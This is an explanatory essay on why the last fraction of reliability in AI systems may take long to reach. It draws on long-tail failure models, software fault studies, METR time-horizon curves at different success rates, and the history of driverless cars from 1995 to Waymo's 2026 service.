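### A model of the long tail

A simple model shows when each version holds. Suppose a company uses an AI to process invoices, and the invoices come in many kinds. Number the kinds from the most common to the rarest, and let the frequency of kind i be proportional to

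1/i^s

The exponent s is greater than 1, and a smaller s means that rare kinds make up more of the total. Suppose also that the AI masters the kinds one at a time, starting with the most common, and never fails on a kind it has mastered. After k kinds, the share of invoices it still gets wrong is proportional to the sum of 1/i^s over all the remaining kinds. An integral gives a good approximation to that sum:

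∫ x^(−s) dx from k to infinity = k^(−(s−1)) / (s − 1)

The failure rate therefore falls roughly as k^(−(s−1)). With s = 2, it is proportional to 1/k, so each additional nine of reliability requires handling ten times as many kinds of cases. With s = 1.5, it is proportional to 1/√k, so each additional nine requires a hundred times as many.

The table below gives the number of kinds the AI has to master. In the last row, each kind is 4% rarer than the one before, so the frequencies fall much faster than in the other rows.

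| Frequency of kind i | For 90% | For 99% | For 99.9% | Data for each further nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i³ | 2 | 6 | 20 | about 32× |
| 1/i² | 6 | 61 | 608 | 100× |
| 1/i^1.5 | 59 | about 5,900 | about 590,000 | 1,000× |
| 4% less each time | 57 | 113 | 170 | 10× |

If every kind takes the same work and s is 2, the AI reaches 90% of the invoices after 6 of the 61 units of work needed for 99%. The other 55 units, about 90% of the effort, add only 9% of the invoices. In the last row, by contrast, each nine takes about 56 more kinds, which matches Karpathy's claim.

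The last column covers the amount of data needed. The AI's developers may need a certain number of examples of each kind before the AI can master it, and rare kinds take longer to turn up. With s = 2, a kind ten times further down the list is a hundred times rarer, so developers need a hundred times as much data to collect the same number of examples. Even in the last row, the amount of data grows tenfold with each nine. So Karpathy could be right that each nine takes the same number of fixes, even though the driving needed to discover what to fix grows tenfold.

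### Evidence from software faults

A program's faults also range from common to extremely rare, and software engineers have studied this pattern for decades. In 1984 Edward Adams published an analysis of faults that IBM's customers had reported. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), the reports came from 1975 to 1980, and a third of them concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of running.

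Suppose a program has 100 faults, each of which causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. A customer who runs it all year would meet one of them about every 50 years. With 5,000 such customers, the manufacturer would hear of about 100 failures a year. Faults that are negligible for each customer therefore create steady work for the manufacturer.

Adams's study also gives a reason to leave many rare faults alone. Fenton and Neil (1999) point out in *Software metrics* that a small share of the faults caused most of the failures customers experienced. Adams concluded that once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer did better to fix most faults only after they caused trouble. Rare faults become a reliability problem only if there are enough of them to cause a substantial share of failures.

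*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why programmers tend to remove the common faults first, even without planning to. They are likely to find a fault early if it causes frequent failures. As programmers remove the common faults, the program fails less often, so the next fault takes longer to find, and fixing it helps less.

Test data from a military-style command and control system illustrate this. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose 11.7-fold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units. If the same relationship continued, each additional nine would multiply the total number of fixes by about eight and the total testing time by about 80. Those figures are close to the row for s = 2, but they come from one program and extrapolate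 from a 3.7-fold improvement to a tenfold one.

Other programs have had a thinner tail of rare faults. In *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, Wagner and Fischer (2016) reported that in past projects at Siemens, each fault caused failures at between 0.92 and 0.96 times the rate of the one before. At those ratios, each additional nine of reliability takes the same number of fixes, between 28 and 56. A model based on this pattern predicted later failures consistently well across several projects, though other models did better on individual projects.

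The command and control system does not fit the pattern at Siemens. Ninety fixes to that system should have cut its failure rate at least 39-fold, but they cut it 3.7-fold. So software has examples of both versions of the argument. A developer can't tell from the early fixes alone which version applies, because the rarest faults have not appeared yet.

In small programs, rare mistakes can account for an even smaller share of the errors. Shape of Code describes an older experiment in which programmers wrote a short program and researchers traced its errors. One mistake caused about 80% of the wrong outputs and a second caused 16%, so fixing those two was enough to remove all but about 4%.

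### Evidence from machine learning

A model's average error often falls as a power of its size or of the amount of training data. A long tail of skills would explain this. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and that the usefulness of skills follows a power law. This theory has the same structure as the invoice model, with skills in place of invoices.

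They tested it on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a neural network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of a hundred zeros and ones was odd or even. The researchers made some subtasks much more common than others, with s equal to 1.4. The network learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly from most to least common, but its average error fell smoothly because it combined hundreds of these sudden improvements.

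That experiment shows that a long tail can produce a smooth power law, but the evidence that it does so in real language models is weaker. Among six language models of increasing size, the average error in predicting the next piece of text fell as size^(−0.083). In the theory, this corresponds to an s of about 1.08, a much heavier tail than any in the table, and halving the error would take a model about 4,000 times as large. However, error on ordinary text is a poor guide to how often an AI fails at a job. Much of that text is unpredictable to any reader, and AI systems have become far more useful through steps that each reduced this error by much less than half.

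Michaud and colleagues also found that error on most pieces of text fell at several model sizes rather than at just one. They think this suggests that most predictions depend on several skills. If so, one new skill can help with many kinds of case, and it is too simple to say that an AI has to master each kind separately.

How much training each skill takes is also uncertain. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares a model in which every further skill takes the same amount of training with one in which rarer skills take longer. With s = 2, a tenfold cut in error takes ten times as much training in the first model and a hundred times as much in the second. Heavy tails seem to be common, and also appear outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found a power law in how often board positions occur when the game-playing program AlphaZero plays Connect Four and Pentago.

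### Rare, difficult or hard to check

In the long-tail model, all the remaining cases are rare. But an AI may also fail on a case because the case is difficult or because the AI's answer is hard to check.

In the invoice example, a supplier that bills in two currencies once a year is a rare case. It is easy to handle once somebody notices it, so most of the effort goes into finding it. Smudged handwritten invoices may arrive every day, so the developers have plenty of examples, but they need an AI that reads better. It is hard to check whether a consultant's fee matches a vaguely worded contract, because two accountants may disagree and the company may never learn who was right.

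In a saying from Bentley's collection, the programmer Marc Donner wrote that 80% of his bugs were syntax errors, 80% of the rest were trivial logic errors, and 80% of what then remained were pointer errors, which left 0.8% that were hard. Those last bugs are rare, but they matter because each one takes so long to solve.

How useful a trend forecast is for the last cases depends on whether they are difficult, rare or hard to check. Time horizons measure progress on difficult tasks, so the trend is relevant evidence if the remaining cases are difficult. It is weaker evidence about rare cases, because METR's suite of 228 tasks cannot contain many of the things that happen once in ten thousand jobs. It provides almost no evidence about work that is hard to check, because METR chose tasks that a computer can score.

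Whatever the reason for an AI's failures, showing that it is reliable also takes about ten times as many test cases each time the acceptable failure rate falls by a factor of ten. To be 95% confident that an AI fails less than 1% of the time, a company needs about 300 representative cases without a single failure, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. An AI might therefore be reliable enough for a job long before anyone could show it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this growth in testing makes it impossible to establish very high reliability by testing, such as the aircraft standard of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight.

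### Why a small remainder matters

A remainder of 10% sounds small, but it limits how much faster a job can go. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share p of a job becomes n times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

By Amdahl's law, automating the tasks that take up a fraction p of a job's time speeds up the job by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), even if the AI does its part instantly. Automating 90% of a job therefore makes it at most ten times faster. If a person has to check the automated part, and checking takes a tenth of the time that part used to take, the limit drops to about 5.3 times.

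Bentley gives the example of a 600-line program that took 14.6 hours to run, of which 66 lines took 13.6 hours. Making those 66 lines instant would have made the program almost 15 times as fast, while making the other 534 lines instant would have made it 7% faster.

The p in Amdahl's law is a share of the working time, which can differ a lot from the share of cases. If an AI handles 90% of a company's invoices, but the other 10% used to take the staff half their time, the work goes only twice as fast. Difficult cases are likely to have this effect, though rare but simple ones may not.

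Amdahl's law also gives companies a reason to keep automating. Raising p from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speed-up from ten to a hundred. If the cases take equal time and s = 2, the second nine takes ten times as much work as the first but also allows ten times the speed. But the law applies to a job of fixed size. A company that can produce ten times as many reports for the same labour may produce more reports, and benefit long before it automates the rest.

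### From effort to calendar time

A forecaster needs to know how many months a nine takes, which depends on how fast the effort grows. Suppose the failure rate falls as

effort^(−a)

Cutting it tenfold then requires 10^(1/a) times as much total effort. If effort doubles every D months, this takes log2(10)/a doublings, and since log2(10) is 3.32, each nine takes

3.32 · D / a months

None of these quantities depends on how many nines the AI already has. As long as a and D stay the same, every nine takes the same calendar time, although each requires many times as much effort as the last.

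In the model of the invoices, a is s − 1 if the effort goes into fixing kinds one by one, and (s − 1)/s if it goes into collecting data. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, and effective compute doubled about every three and a half months up to 2025. The table applies both rates:

| a | Effort for each nine | Time per nine if effort doubles every 6 months | Every 3.5 months |
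|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2× | 10 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 10× | 20 months | 12 months |
| 1/2 | 100× | 40 months | 23 months |
| 1/3 | 1,000× | 60 months | 35 months |

The two sides of the debate may be making different assumptions about how fast effort grows. Most people who have seen a project stall at 90% worked in a team of roughly constant size. If a is 1 and such a team reaches 90% in its first year, it needs nine more years to reach 99% and another 90 to reach 99.9%. If total effort doubles every six months instead, each of those steps takes 20 months. People who extend AI trends assume this kind of growth, so they can accept the Pareto-style argument about effort without expecting a long delay.

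If every nine takes the same amount of work, as in Karpathy's version, exponential growth in effort would make each nine faster than the last. If cumulative effort doubles every six months, the second nine takes six months, the third three and a half, and the fourth two and a half. Karpathy recalled that Tesla had gone through two or three nines in about five years, which is 20 to 30 months for each. If Tesla's effort grew over that period, evenly spaced nines would mean that the work per nine was rising. But Karpathy was unsure how many nines there had been, so his recollection is not enough to show which version is right. The longer public record of driverless cars provides a better test.

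The assumption that effort keeps doubling is the weakest part of the calculation. With a = 1, going from 99% to 99.999% takes a thousand times as much total effort. A project that cost $100 million at 99% would cost $100 billion at 99.999%. AI companies have sustained growth like that in spending on general-purpose models for several years, but few companies would do so to improve invoice processing. The trend in AI spending applies to a particular job only if general progress also fixes that job's remaining cases.

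### When one advance fixes many failures

General progress can fix rare failures without anyone working through them one by one, if the failures have something in common. Suppose each new generation of models learns to handle a random half of the kinds of case the previous generation failed on. The failure rate then halves with each generation, no matter how many kinds remain or how rare they are. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about 3.3 generations. If the generations come at regular intervals, reliability improves at a steady pace.

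Patel raised a similar objection with Karpathy. He argued that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and enough common sense to handle unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic down the road. General-purpose models now have some of that ability, so using one in a new line of work might be like taking a finished driverless car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years.

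Karpathy was not convinced, because he thought the models still had many gaps and it was unclear how much they provided without extra effort. He conceded that a special-purpose system may be harder to build in some ways because it does not emerge from more general work. AI has improved a great deal since that conversation, but Karpathy's doubt was about rare failures, and a longer 50% time horizon does not show how many of those have disappeared.

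The objection is strong for failures that come from a general weakness, such as misreading a document or losing track of a plan, but it fails when the remaining cases depend on separate facts that general ability can't supply. For example, a better model still won't know that one supplier's invoices always leave out the shipping charge unless somebody tells it or it can look that up. Failures that remain after several generations of models are also likely to be those that general progress helps least, so each new generation may fix a smaller share of what is left.

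New versions can also introduce new failures. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of software reliability assume perfect repairs, although a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. Replacing an AI model changes behaviour on every case at once, including those the old one got right.

### When checking can replace reliability

A company may not need a more reliable AI if it can catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI gets each case right 90% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a check catches every error. With up to three attempts per case, the success rate rises to 99.9%. This improvement requires little more than some additional computing, because most cases need only one attempt.

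Real checks miss some errors. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and retries until its answer passes a check. If the check catches nine errors in ten and never rejects a correct answer, about 1.1% of the final answers are still wrong. The check raises accuracy from 90% to about 99%, and more attempts cannot raise it further. The people or programs doing the checking now face the problem that the AI had before, since they have to catch the rare and unusual errors too.

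It is just as doubtful that attempts fail independently. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's repeated runs on a task usually all succeed or all fail, so trying again often repeats the failure. Using several different AIs might help more, but they can make the same mistakes. In an experiment described by Shape of Code, coding agents wrote 59 programs to the same specification, and each program was tested on a million inputs. Fourteen gave exactly 421 wrong outputs. Two of the 14 were written by different companies' models in different programming languages. On five other sets of inputs, their error counts never differed by more than two.

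If two such programs failed independently, they would both be wrong on the same input about once in six million tries. Their nearly identical error counts suggest that they fail on mostly the same inputs, although nobody has yet traced the mistakes. If so, a system that compared their answers would miss many of the errors it was meant to catch.

Retrying also requires that the first attempt did no harm. An AI can rewrite a bad draft, but it can't take back a payment that has reached the wrong account. Mistakes can do more damage in long tasks, because an early one can spoil hours of later work before anyone notices.

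### When people fail too

An AI that replaces people has to be good enough for the job, and people make mistakes too. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery. Surgeons were known to make a fair number of errors, so a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk to patients. It could also operate where a human surgeon could not. In work like this, reliability beyond the human level would improve on current practice, and waiting for it may do more harm than using the AI.

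This reply is much weaker where people rarely fail. Patel cites a figure of one mistake per 400,000 miles for human drivers, or about one every seven years. Matching that takes many nines of reliability, however one counts the decisions in a mile. Comparing error rates can also mislead, because an AI may fail on cases that any person would find easy. If a company designed its safeguards around human mistakes, for instance by requiring a second signature on large payments, they may not catch the AI's mistakes.

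Patel pointed out that a coding agent works constantly, so it would get through seven years' worth of a programmer's output in much less than seven years. If the agent works 20 times as fast as a person and makes serious mistakes at the same rate per line of code, a company that used to have one such mistake every seven years will have one about every four months.

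## Succeeding half the time and succeeding almost always

A company that needs an AI to succeed 99 times in 100 may have to give it much shorter tasks than its 50% horizon suggests. For the AIs of late 2026, that could mean tasks that take minutes instead of a day or more. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon directly, and estimates of it depend on how researchers expect the success rate to fall as tasks get longer.

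### How small failures add up

Suppose a task is a series of steps, an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is then 0.99^n. That chance is 90% for 10 steps, 50% for 69 and 37% for 100. The AI's 50% horizon is therefore 69 steps, and its 99% horizon is one step.

Small improvements add up in the same way. If the AI fails 0.1% of steps instead of 1%, its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. Someone who tested only single steps would see the score rise from 99% to 99.9% and might not realise that the AI can now do tasks ten times as long.

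The calculation assumes that the AI never recovers from a mistake. If it notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes, only the other tenth ruin the task, and raising the repair rate to 95% doubles the length of the tasks it can do. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of better recovery when they read transcripts of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failed runs, a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later reasoning model o1 did this in only 2 of 32, though it gave up too early in 16.

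### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data. In the half-life model, an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are human time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting this equal to a required success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

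t = h · log2(1/p)

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon ten times shorter.

Ord used the model to explain why an AI that completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks less often. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 50% chance of getting through Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

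Ord's curves fitted METR's results for six AIs about as well as METR's own curves did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord called this evidence only suggestive and did not run a formal statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which is within the margin of error. But across AIs, the measured 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon, while the half-life model predicts 3.1 times. The half-life model therefore seems too optimistic about tasks shorter than the 50% horizon.

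### Three curves for the same AI

METR's logistic curve gives a different answer. In that curve the odds of success are (h/t)^β, so the horizon at success rate p is

t = h · ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, β is about 0.86 and the 99% horizon is about 1/207 of the 50% horizon. This result is sensitive to the measured gap. A fourfold gap would give 1/99, and a sixfold gap about 1/380.

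Ord later gave up the constant failure rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, described a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1 this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. The best-fitting k was below 1 for every AI, and usually around 0.6. Here is what the three curves give for an AI with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the longest that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026:

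| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve, with a fivefold gap | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

The 80% horizons differ by about a factor of two and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. All the numbers in the last column are extrapolations. Kwa and colleagues wrote that they had too little data to measure horizons confidently at success rates such as 95%, let alone 99%. Curves that agree at 50% and 80% can still differ at higher success rates. For example, a Weibull curve with the same fivefold gap between its 50% and 80% horizons as METR's curve has a 99% horizon of 4 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for METR's.

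METR's curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because it seemed more plausible in advance. He still concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". There is good reason to distrust the Weibull at very short lengths, because it implies that human contractors have a 99% horizon of about a twentieth of a second. That figure follows from the k of 0.37 that the same analysis gave them and their success rate of about half on tasks of an hour and a half.

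### What happens during a task

The falling failure rate may not be real either. Suppose an AI has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks, so 28% of its attempts fail in the first hour. Of the attempts that last ten hours, only 7% fail in the next hour, because almost all of them are on the easier kind of task. The AI seems to become more reliable as it works, although its failure rate on each task never changes.

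Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out that if an AI's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise during each task. Most of METR's measurements are in that range, so the shape of the curve cannot show that AIs become more reliable during a task.

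Repeated runs of the same task help to separate differences between tasks from changes during a task. Zhao found no evidence in METR's runs that failure rates fall as a task goes on. The main analysis suggested a rise for nine of the ten strongest models on the enlarged task suite, but none of the ten showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The analysis also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

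Zhao tested that last assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step depended on the previous answer. Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The assumption also failed in three more experiments, including one with a model from another developer. The long version's prompt contained longer lists of numbers, which explained most of the effect for Qwen3-8B and about half for the other model.

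The experiments show that a long task can be harder from the start, which neither the half-life model nor the Weibull curve allows for. However, arithmetic chains are very different from software projects, and both models were much weaker than the best models of 2026. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, with the correct starting value, its failure rate fell back to roughly that of a short task. A company that can check the work halfway through may also reduce failures by splitting up a long job.

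Other controlled tests support a roughly constant failure rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and compared three patterns for how success declines as tasks get longer: a constant chance of failure per step, a straight line and a sudden drop. The constant rate fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed. For such models, the 99% horizon would be close to the 50% horizon. The comparison did not include a gradually falling or rising failure rate, so it does not settle the disagreement over METR's data.

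### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

Differences between tasks also affect what an 80% horizon means. It could be the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of typical difficulty, or on a task picked at random. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task, a 95% chance on the easier half of one-hour tasks, and a 46% chance on the harder half. Its chance on a random one-hour task is then about 70%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, because no chance can go above 100%. The two definitions agree for a 50% horizon, because there is as much room above 50% as below it.

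*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the 2026 reanalysis that compared four growth paths, estimated how much harder or easier each task is than its length suggests. Its 80% horizons for random tasks were about a tenth of METR's. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimated 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. For a more recent model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated 5 minutes for random tasks and 110 minutes for typical ones, compared with METR's 42.

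Thomas Kwa of METR disputed the explanation. METR fits its curve to the results of all tasks at each length, so variation in difficulty should already make the curve shallower and its 80% horizon shorter. The reanalysis's author accepted that METR had not calculated a horizon for typical tasks, but doubted that METR's figure was right for randomly chosen ones. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty.

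The tenfold correction is therefore doubtful. But if reasonable methods can put the 80% horizon anywhere from a tenth to twice METR's value, a 99% horizon calculated from it is little more than a guess.

An 8-minute 99% horizon would apply to random tasks from METR's suite, but a company with one recurring job needs to know how the AI does on that job, which may be much easier than others of the same length. AIs tend to succeed every time on some tasks of a given length and never on others, so a company that can identify the first kind may safely use the AI for much longer tasks than the 99% horizon suggests.

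### The gap as a delay

A horizon 207 times shorter sounds like a fundamental barrier, but it's less than eight doublings. If horizons at every success rate double at the same pace, a horizon that is G times shorter reaches any given length later by

D · log2(G)

where D is the doubling time, just as for a level error of that size. The fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, for example, is 2.3 doublings. The table shows how many months each horizon would lag behind the 50% horizon:

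| Success rate | Half-life model, 207 days per doubling | Half-life model, 3.6 months | METR's curve, 207 days | METR's curve, 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| 99% | 42 | 22 | 52 | 28 |
| 99.9% | 64 | 34 | 79 | 42 |

The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives a 99% delay of 37 months at the recent pace. As long as growth stays fast, people who disagree widely about the length of the 99% horizon will therefore differ by a year or so about when it will reach a given length.

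At the recent pace, the first two curves put the 99% horizon at a working month between July and the end of 2029, compared with September 2027 for the 50% horizon. At 207 days per doubling, the 99% horizon would reach a month between late 2031 and late 2032, compared with May 2028 for the 50% horizon. Someone can therefore fully accept METR's trend and still expect reliable month-long work to arrive years after the first successes.

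### What would make the delay grow

The delay will be longer if growth slows before the more reliable horizon reaches the same length. If horizons double every 3.6 months until the 50% horizon reaches a month, and every 207 days after that, then under the half-life model the 99% horizon reaches a month 42 months after the 50% horizon does. Without the slowdown, it would take 22 months. High success rates are more vulnerable to limits on money, chips and electricity because more of the doublings they need are still to come.

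The 99% horizon could also grow more slowly than the 50% horizon, as the Pareto-style argument predicts. If it starts at 23 minutes and doubles every 5 months, while the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach month-long tasks 34 months after the 50% horizon does. The delay is longer for longer tasks.

Some failures may not depend on task length. An AI might misread the instructions in 1% of tasks, however short they are. This would hardly change its 50% horizon, but it would have no 99% horizon until someone fixed the problem. You could not detect the problem from growth in the 50% horizon. Rare types of cases can have a similar effect if general progress does not improve the AI's performance on them.

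The evidence so far suggests a stable gap between horizons, but only at moderate success rates. The 50% and 80% horizons grew together from 2019 to 2025, so METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates. Ord also noted that the Weibull k had changed little as models improved. Claude Opus 4.5 is a partial exception. Its 50% horizon is nearly five hours, roughly seven times its 80% horizon of about 42 minutes. Ord expected a lower k to explain this unusually wide gap, and was puzzled when the fitted k was ordinary. An 80% horizon still allows one failure in five, so its growth is weak evidence about failures that happen once in a hundred tasks.

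### Measuring success near 100%

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would settle much of this, but faulty tasks make it difficult. Suppose 2% of the tasks in a test are impossible or have a scoring program that rejects correct answers. Even a perfect AI would score only 98%, so the test could never show a 99% horizon. Under the half-life model, the same faults would shorten a measured 50% horizon by only about 3%.

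Wrong time labels cause a similar problem. Suppose 2% of the tasks labelled as five minutes really take a skilled person several hours, and an AI fails half of those. Those failures make up 1% of its attempts at tasks with that label, so to reach a 99% success rate it would have to succeed at every task that really takes five minutes. Such labelling errors are likely because METR's measurements of human times are noisy.

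METR would also need many more very short tasks, since those are the ones on which an AI's success rate might be close to 99%. According to METR, very short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably. Running the existing tasks more often would not solve the problem, because repeated runs of one task mostly give the same result. METR's usual six runs also do not show that an AI is reliable on a particular task, because an AI that succeeded only 61% of the time would still pass all six about 5% of the time.

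Human results have the same limits. METR's contractors succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at tasks lasting at most 30 seconds. Epoch AI notes that their success rate fell to about 50% on one-hour tasks, partly because some lacked the right expertise and the pay encouraged guessing or giving up early. These skilled professionals might have no measurable time horizon either at the 99% success rate people propose for AI.

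## Driverless cars as a test of the argument

People who argue that the last cases take the longest usually cite driverless cars, whose public record covers three decades. A computer steered a car across most of the United States in 1995, but the public could not hail a driverless taxi until 2020. Rare situations on the road explain only part of that 25-year gap.

### From 98% of the steering to driverless taxis

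In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a Pontiac minivan. A program called RALPH found the road in video images and turned the steering wheel. According to a team member's account in The Robot Report, RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. The researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5*.

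The other 1.8% still left a lot to do. The researchers had to steer for about one mile in 55, while American drivers in 2013 had about one reported crash every 526,000 miles. The comparison is loose because a mile steered by hand is much less serious than a crash, but the figures differ by a factor of nearly 10,000, or four nines of reliability. In 1995 the team said fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. In 2015 Pomerleau told Carnegie Mellon University that commercial vehicles were probably another five or ten years off, which was about right.

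Progress on demonstrations was much faster. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert, and none of the 15 entrants got further than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. In 2009 Google hired several of the racers and challenged them to complete ten 100-mile routes in California without a human taking over, which they did in about a year.

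A car can pass a test like Google's long before it is safe. If it needs help once every 100 miles on average, it has a 37% chance of completing a 100-mile route without help. A team that can keep trying would need about 27 attempts in total, on average, to complete all ten routes.

Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. In September 2026 it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Herger (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) counted 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*). In California alone, customers took about 357,000 rides a week in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California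 Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Waymo has at least one rival of similar size. The Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Tesla began offering taxi rides in Texas in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car.

### Promises and bets

Many forecasts of driverless cars were too early, as critics of AI forecasts often point out:

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Outcome |
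|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin: self-driving cars for ordinary people | 2012 | 2017 | First public driverless taxis in 2020 |
| Ford: taxis without steering wheels | 2016 | 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
| General Motors: driverless taxis in big cities | 2017 | 2019 | Public rides in San Francisco in 2022, abandoned in 2024 |
| Elon Musk: a million self-driving Teslas | 2019 | 2020 | First taxi rides in 2025 |

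In 2019 the roboticist Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that he had been warning for more than two years that driverless cars would take longer than many people predicted.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano found that most experts were sceptical too. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023, and he then made about a dozen similar bets because everyone disagreed with him. He conceded them all in *Self driving car bets* (2023), where he wrote that a 30 to 40% chance would have been more reasonable than his original 60%. Waymo had reached ten metropolitan areas by August 2026, about three years after the deadline in his seven-year forecast. His 2023 median forecast of about January 2026 was much closer.

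The journalist Timothy Lee made a longer bet. In *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), he bet $500 against the writer Ryan Avent, who thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. Lee bet that on her 16th birthday in 2026, a person without a licence could not get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia and sleep until it arrived. For Avent to win, the car had to be commercially available, and nobody could help guide it, on board or remotely.

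Lee expected bad weather and other difficult conditions to take a lot of work. He also thought that turning a prototype into a product would take longer than people expected, that manufacturers would face large lawsuits, and that regulators would be slow. He wrote that sixteen years might be enough to solve either the technical or the legal problems, but that regulators would not start in earnest until the cars were about as safe as human drivers.

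Lee won in March 2026, as he reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). He and Avent discussed the result on Lee's podcast, AI Summer. But Lee had been too pessimistic in doubting that self-driving cars would be available to consumers before the 2030s.

The ban on remote help might have decided the bet even if Waymo had offered the trip. Waymo's cars in California stop for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, according to Hubbard. Washington is about 140 miles from Philadelphia, so at that rate only half of trips between the two cities would need no help. The rate on motorways may be lower.

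### What the remaining cases were

Some of the failures came from situations that a human driver would have understood at once. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted the pickup's path.

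A rare case also helped end Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits later that month, partly because officials said Cruise had withheld video of the dragging.

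One way to deal with unusual cases is to map streets in advance. Waymo maps them in detail before offering rides there, so its cars already have the locations of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, though roadworks can make a map wrong overnight.

Simulation helps with cases that are too rare to wait for. Waymo's fleet encounters an event that happens once in ten million miles about five times a quarter, while a simulator can run thousands of variations of a single recorded encounter. But engineers still have to know about the case or generate it by chance.

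Extra sensors help a car miss fewer things. Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), while Tesla relies on cameras alone (Contrary Research, *Tesla, Waymo, and the Great Sensor Debate*). If two sensors each independently missed one obstacle in a thousand, both would miss only one in a million. The real gain is smaller because heavy rain or snow can affect several sensors at once.

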